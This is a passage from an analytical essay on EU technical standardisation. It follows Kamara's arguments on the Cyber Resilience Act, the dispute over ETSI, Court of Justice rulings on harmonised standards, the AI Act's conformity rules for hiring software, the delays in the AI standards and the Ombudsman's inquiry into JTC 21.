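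Kamara also claims that European standards can be a building block of cyber resilience only if organisations develop them through an open and inclusive process. Standards increasingly affect social interests and fundamental rights, so developing them is not a purely technical task. For example, a doll with poor security could let a stranger listen to a child. Engineers can estimate how difficult an attack would be, but parents and consumer groups also have a legitimate interest in how much risk a manufacturer may leave in a toy.

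Finally, Kamara argues that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI must work together for the process to be open and inclusive. The article's subtitle, "a tale of two solitudes", suggests that they had not cooperated enough. The phrase is best known from Hugh MacLennan's 1945 novel about English- and French-speaking Canadians who share a country but remain strangers. Here, one solitude is presumably CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on cybersecurity and data protection, and the other is ETSI, which has its own cybersecurity committee.

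The link between cooperation and inclusiveness is the least certain part of the argument, because the three organisations could coordinate perfectly and still exclude consumer groups. Cooperation could make participation easier, though, since a group with one cybersecurity expert will struggle to follow separate committees with different procedures. The security argument for cooperation seems stronger. A talking doll may combine software, a radio connection and a phone app, and an attacker can exploit a weakness that the separate standards for these parts do not cover.

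The organisations have since moved closer to what Kamara wanted. All three accepted the Commission's request for standards under the act on 3 April 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*. ETSI (2026) says it is developing 18 standards for particular kinds of products and working with CEN and CENELEC on the "horizontal" standards, which apply across products. An ETSI representative told IoT Insider that its working group also meets monthly with the CEN-CENELEC group responsible for those. The meetings should help prevent gaps and duplication, but they don't necessarily make it easier for a consumer group to take part.

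### Kanevskaia's response and the dispute over ETSI

Kamara's article belonged to a special issue about ETSI, whose legitimacy had become controversial. Kanevskaia, Delimatsis and Bijlmakers (2024) wrote in the issue's introduction, *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)*, that ETSI had received most of the recent criticism of European standardisation. Companies, including those based outside Europe, can join ETSI directly, whereas the members of CEN and CENELEC are national organisations. *Vulnerabilities of European telecommunication systems and the EU's concerns about ETSI's legitimacy* (De Vries, 2024) discusses the Commission's concern about foreign involvement in ETSI's procedures.

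The December 2022 amendment on voting by national standardisation bodies addressed this concern and made compliance with the new rule a condition for receiving a standardisation request.

The Commission went further with AI. It had earlier planned to rely on all three organisations, but its draft request of 5 December 2022 included only CEN and CENELEC, as ActuIA reported. The final request of 22 May 2023 went to the same two, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in *Standardisation Request AI* that the Commission had left out one of the three organisations that EU law recognises. In the special issue, Cantero Gamito examined how the exclusion might affect EU lawmaking and the consistency of regulation.

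Olia Kanevskaia responded to both Cantero Gamito and Kamara in the commentary *The Commission strikes back* (2024). Kanevskaia starts from the premise that the Commission is trying to gain authority over technology by tightening its control of ETSI. The Commission justifies this with concerns about ETSI's legitimacy and procedural safeguards. Kanevskaia concludes that the Commission's approach could damage both the EU's position in global technology and the legitimacy of European standardisation.

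Kamara and Kanevskaia agree that legitimacy matters, but they see different problems. Kamara wants the standardisation organisations to open their procedures and work together in support of EU cybersecurity policy. Kanevskaia criticises the Commission and sees a danger in its efforts to control ETSI more closely. Kamara's argument for joint work also seems to count against leaving ETSI out of the AI request, but Kamara's article is about the Cyber Resilience Act, and Cantero Gamito dealt with the AI case.

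The Commission's later decision to include ETSI in the Cyber Resilience Act request suggests that it wanted to change the terms of ETSI's involvement but still needed ETSI's expertise. More recent research by Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux* (2026), supports Kanevskaia's view that the Commission is seeking greater control. They studied AI standardisation through documents, conference observations and ten interviews, and spoke off the record to many officials and lobbyists. They found that the Commission had, by its own admission, been exceptionally active in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

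Hennessy and Mügge also warn that such interference might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, but they do not show that it has done so. It could instead strengthen legitimacy in a committee made up mostly of company engineers, if Commission officials raise the interests of people who are otherwise unrepresented.

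## From cybersecurity to the AI Act, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 Kamara gave a lecture at the University of Luxembourg on the benefits and risks for legislators of relying on standards bodies for expertise, using cybersecurity as the example. The public slides begin with a remark by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein that regulation needs strong empirical foundations, with careful analysis in advance and a later review of what worked. The knowledge this requires is partly scientific and partly practical, and standards committees can offer both because many of their members build and test products for a living.

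Kamara does not dispute that this expertise is useful. The lecture uses the case law of the EU's Court of Justice to examine how much legal power that expertise gives the committees.

### Four judgments on private standards

Kamara asked whether standards, which are voluntary by definition, are voluntary in practice, and turned first to *Fra.bo*, a case about copper fittings. The company Fra.bo applied for a certificate from DVGW, a private German association that wrote its own standards and tested products against them. DVGW accepted the application, then reassessed it and refused. In the meantime it had added a 3,000-hour test to the standard, and it would not accept results from a laboratory it had not accredited.

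DVGW argued that a private association did not have to respect the free movement of goods, the EU principle that limits barriers to trade between member states. The Court disagreed. Germany did not fund DVGW or have a decisive influence over it, but German law presumed that products with its certificate met national requirements. No other body could certify these fittings, and the alternative, an assessment by experts, was so expensive and poorly defined that companies made little or no use of it. DVGW therefore had the power in practice to decide which fittings entered the German market. The reasoning depends heavily on these facts, so a company with a cheap alternative would have a weaker case.

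*James Elliott* (2016) concerned a construction product that contained more sulphur than a harmonised standard allowed and damaged the floors of a building. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, because authorities use it to establish whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published a reference to it. The Court could therefore interpret the standard, but it held that the standard did not bind a national court in a contract dispute between private parties.

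The third case, *Stichting Rookpreventie*, concerned the measurement of emissions from filter cigarettes. EU legislation made ISO's measurement standards mandatory, but the Court held that such standards bind the public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. This was awkward for harmonised standards, because the Official Journal contains only a reference to them and the full text is usually sold. According to *Is it really all about the money*, an article on this line of cases, the Court had rather conveniently avoided the question of public availability until *Public.Resource.Org*.

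That case began in 2018, when two organisations that campaign for transparency, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, and the EU's General Court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. In summarising the Court's reasoning, Kamara stresses the Commission's central role in requesting, supervising and financing standards, and people's need to read a standard before they can challenge the presumption it creates. For example, a parent who thinks a wooden train is dangerous cannot show that the standard missed the danger without knowing what it requires.

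Both sides claimed that the ruling left them in a good position. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset" of European standardisation, while CEN and CENELEC stressed that harmonised standards remained under copyright. A second case involving the Dutch anti-smoking foundation, decided on 21 April 2026, did not settle the disagreement. CEN and CENELEC write in *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) that the Court confirmed the public's need for access and again did not rule on whether copyright exists. They have an interest in this reading because they earn money from standards, but it does suggest that they now accept the principle of access.

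ISO and IEC have been less accommodating. They asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision of 27 September 2024 to release some of their international standards in response to access requests (case T-631/24; *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). They argue that the Commission should have consulted them, that no overriding public interest applies to their standards, and that it owed them fair compensation for their intellectual property. The case was pending when Kamara gave the lecture, and the General Court does not appear to have ruled since.

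Legislators may settle part of the dispute first. Kamara listed ideas from the consultation on revising Regulation 1025/2012, including free publication of the legally relevant content of standards, voting rights for small firms and consumer groups, and a minimum share of places for under-represented interests. The Commission's October 2026 proposal includes free access. If it becomes law, standards bodies will probably need other income to replace lost sales.

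### Why expertise needs scrutiny

Kamara concluded that legislators should be cautious when they use standards in law, because technical expertise and good practices are "far from neutral contributions". The slides describe standards as a market instrument, made by and for market players. For example, a committee that decides how long the maker of a talking doll must provide security updates also divides costs and risks between the maker and the child. Kamara therefore wants a thorough review of a standard's quality and attention to whose interests the committee represents.

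In the lecture, Kamara also identified safeguards that are missing when private standards acquire legal force. Courts do not review them as they review legislation, and standards organisations are not liable when a defective product follows a bad standard. She also questioned their "throughput legitimacy", which depends on how fair and open the process is between the first request and the final text. In *James Elliott*, the Court accepted that it could interpret a harmonised standard. This only partly answers the concern about judicial review, because it does not give an injured person a practical way to have a poor standard annulled.

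International standards need particular care. Kamara explained that ISO and IEC do not write them with one region's laws in mind, so their terms and scope may differ from those of EU law even when an annex mentions EU law. The 2014 paper on the cloud privacy standard described the same problem. In October 2025, Kamara also gave an invited talk in Cagliari, *Standards as legal transplants in EU digital laws*. In comparative law, a legal transplant is a rule that one legal system takes from another.

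### The AI Act's rules for a maker of hiring software

Kamara's most direct work on the AI Act is *Standards, certificates, registration* (Kamara, 2026), chapter 21 of the commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Malgieri, Gonzalez Fuster, Mantelero and colleagues, 2026), which Hart Publishing released in May 2026. The table of contents lists Kamara as the chapter's sole author. The chapter covers Articles 40, 41 and 44 to 49, which govern much of how a high-risk AI system reaches the market.

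The AI Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so a company that sells it must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties are broad, and the Act does not specify how many applicants from each group the company should include in its tests, or how large a difference in results between men and women is too large.

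If the company follows a cited harmonised standard, Article 40 gives it the same presumption of conformity as the toy maker. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which would have to show that the software does not comply.

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when there is no suitable standard, for instance because the standards organisations reject its request, miss the deadline or do too little to address fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard in the Official Journal and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. Common specifications also create a presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

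Articles 44 and 45 concern certificates from notified bodies, which are independent assessors designated by a member state. A certificate for a system listed in Annex III, which includes hiring software, lasts at most four years, and the assessor can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer complies. Assessors must inform the authorities about the certificates they issue and refuse. The maker of hiring software does not need a certificate, because Article 43 has it assess its own system, but some biometric systems need an outside assessment.

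Article 46 lets an authority allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. A system that ranks job applicants is unlikely to qualify, so the company will follow the usual procedure. It signs a declaration of conformity under Article 47 and keeps it available for ten years. It then applies the CE marking under Article 48, digitally if it supplies the software only in digital form, and registers itself and the product in an EU database under Article 49.

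The CE marking therefore does not prove to a rejected applicant that anyone outside the company tested the software. The company checks its own software before selling it, as camera manufacturers do with their products under EN 17529, though authorities can investigate later. This makes the quality of the harmonised standard more important. If it requires only a superficial test for discrimination, a company can truthfully declare that it followed the standard while its software continues to reject qualified people.

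### Late standards and new deadlines

The AI standards are late. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, and the Commission sent its first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The work covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards do not cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for these models, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

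Adopting an existing international standard would have saved time, but the European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable as a basis for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The standard's concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's, and its objectives also differed. These differences go beyond terminology and support Kamara's warning about international standards.

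In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. A year later the Commission wrote that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays and that the Official Journal did not yet cite any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission was not planning common specifications at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. In spring 2026 it still expected the first standards to be published during the year, followed by its own review.

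Legislators responded by postponing the duties. The EU published the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For hiring software and other systems listed in the Act's Annex III, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the extra time should allow the standards, guidelines and national authorities to be ready before enforcement begins. For some other high-risk systems, the rules apply from 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

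Under the Commission's original proposal, described in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The adopted law keeps that date but drops the earlier trigger. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and further delays in the committee will not automatically postpone applicants' protection. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, a small software company will have to work out the requirements with less help than a large competitor can afford.

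Formally, the AI standards are what Kamara's dissertation calls facilitating standards, because a company may choose another way to comply. But legislators postponed the duties by sixteen months, partly to wait for the standards. This suggests legislators see them as nearly necessary in practice, which strengthens the case for examining how JTC 21 writes them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, made a related argument in a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up the minutes and working documents. Kamara discussed the case in the Luxembourg lecture and said it was relevant to standardisation requests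 under all digital laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broader discretionary choices about the design and use of high-risk AI systems, as well as technical ones. This is close to Kamara's view that expertise is not neutral.

The Commission defended its oversight in a detailed reply. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attended meetings and explained the law but did not draft standards. The Commission also planned to assess the finished standards with its own experts rather than outside consultants.

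The reply was less reassuring on transparency. The Commission said it did not know whom the experts worked for, because the committee's internal platform showed only which national body had appointed them. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling covers only standards cited in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, so the ruling does not require their disclosure.

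The distinction has some legal logic, because a draft does not create a presumption of conformity. But it also gives outsiders their strongest right of access only when the text is finished and harder to change. They can comment on drafts during a public enquiry, but a draft does not show who proposed a weak test or whose objection removed a stronger one. The European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in access might extend to such documents.

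The Commission also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry fills the committee. But the total includes independents, and the complaint was partly about consultants whose clients are unknown. Headcounts also don't measure differences in time and money. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The funding does give them a real presence, since ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and the trade unions lead the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

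The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so the result does not establish that CEN and CENELEC are open enough. The decision therefore does not refute Kamara's concern about their procedures, though it weakens the claim that the Commission exercises little control over the outcome.

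### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

Greater openness would not settle whether standards are suitable for protecting rights. In May 2025, Kamara was an examiner on the doctoral jury in Paris of Mélanie Gornet, who is sceptical that they are. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues that the European approach leaves many value judgments to the standards committees, which avoid making them by writing in general terms. The standards therefore risk repeating the ethical principles and legal duties they were supposed to make practical.

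Gornet also interviewed JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find time and money for the work. The emphasis on fundamental rights confused some technical specialists. These interviews help explain how large companies could have more influence even on a committee with diverse members.

Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who supervised the thesis, go further and argue that technical standards can't certify that an AI system respects fundamental rights. The hiring software example makes this plausible. A standard can require the company to compare how often its software recommends men and women, and an auditor can check the calculation. But whether a difference is unlawful discrimination depends on the job, the reasons for the difference and the law, so a general test can't settle the question in advance.

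The legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac wants standards to incorporate fundamental rights. If companies design their systems around standards that leave rights out, engineers may consider those rights too late or not at all. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has taken a step in this direction by signing an agreement with CEN and CENELEC to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21. Its advice could improve the tests in a standard, but it would not give the committee a court's authority to decide when discrimination is lawful.

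The two positions can be reconciled, because a standard can require useful safeguards, as Ho-Dac wants, without certifying that every decision made with the software is lawful. In the thesis, Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses, where the requirements can be more precise. A hiring standard could specify which groups to compare and when a person must review a rejection. The committee would still make value judgments, but these would be easier to see and dispute.

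Kamara's Luxembourg slides do not address whether standards can certify respect for fundamental rights, and serving on the jury does not imply agreement with Gornet. Kamara's work on data protection is compatible with parts of both positions. In it, Kamara treats standards as a way to put legal duties into practice, as Ho-Dac's approach requires, but also holds that they cannot replace the law and may cover only peripheral parts of what a company does with people's data. The lecture differs mainly in paying more attention to who writes and reviews the standards. Those questions matter on either view because even a standard that certifies nothing about rights can determine which tests a company runs before deploying software that can reject people.
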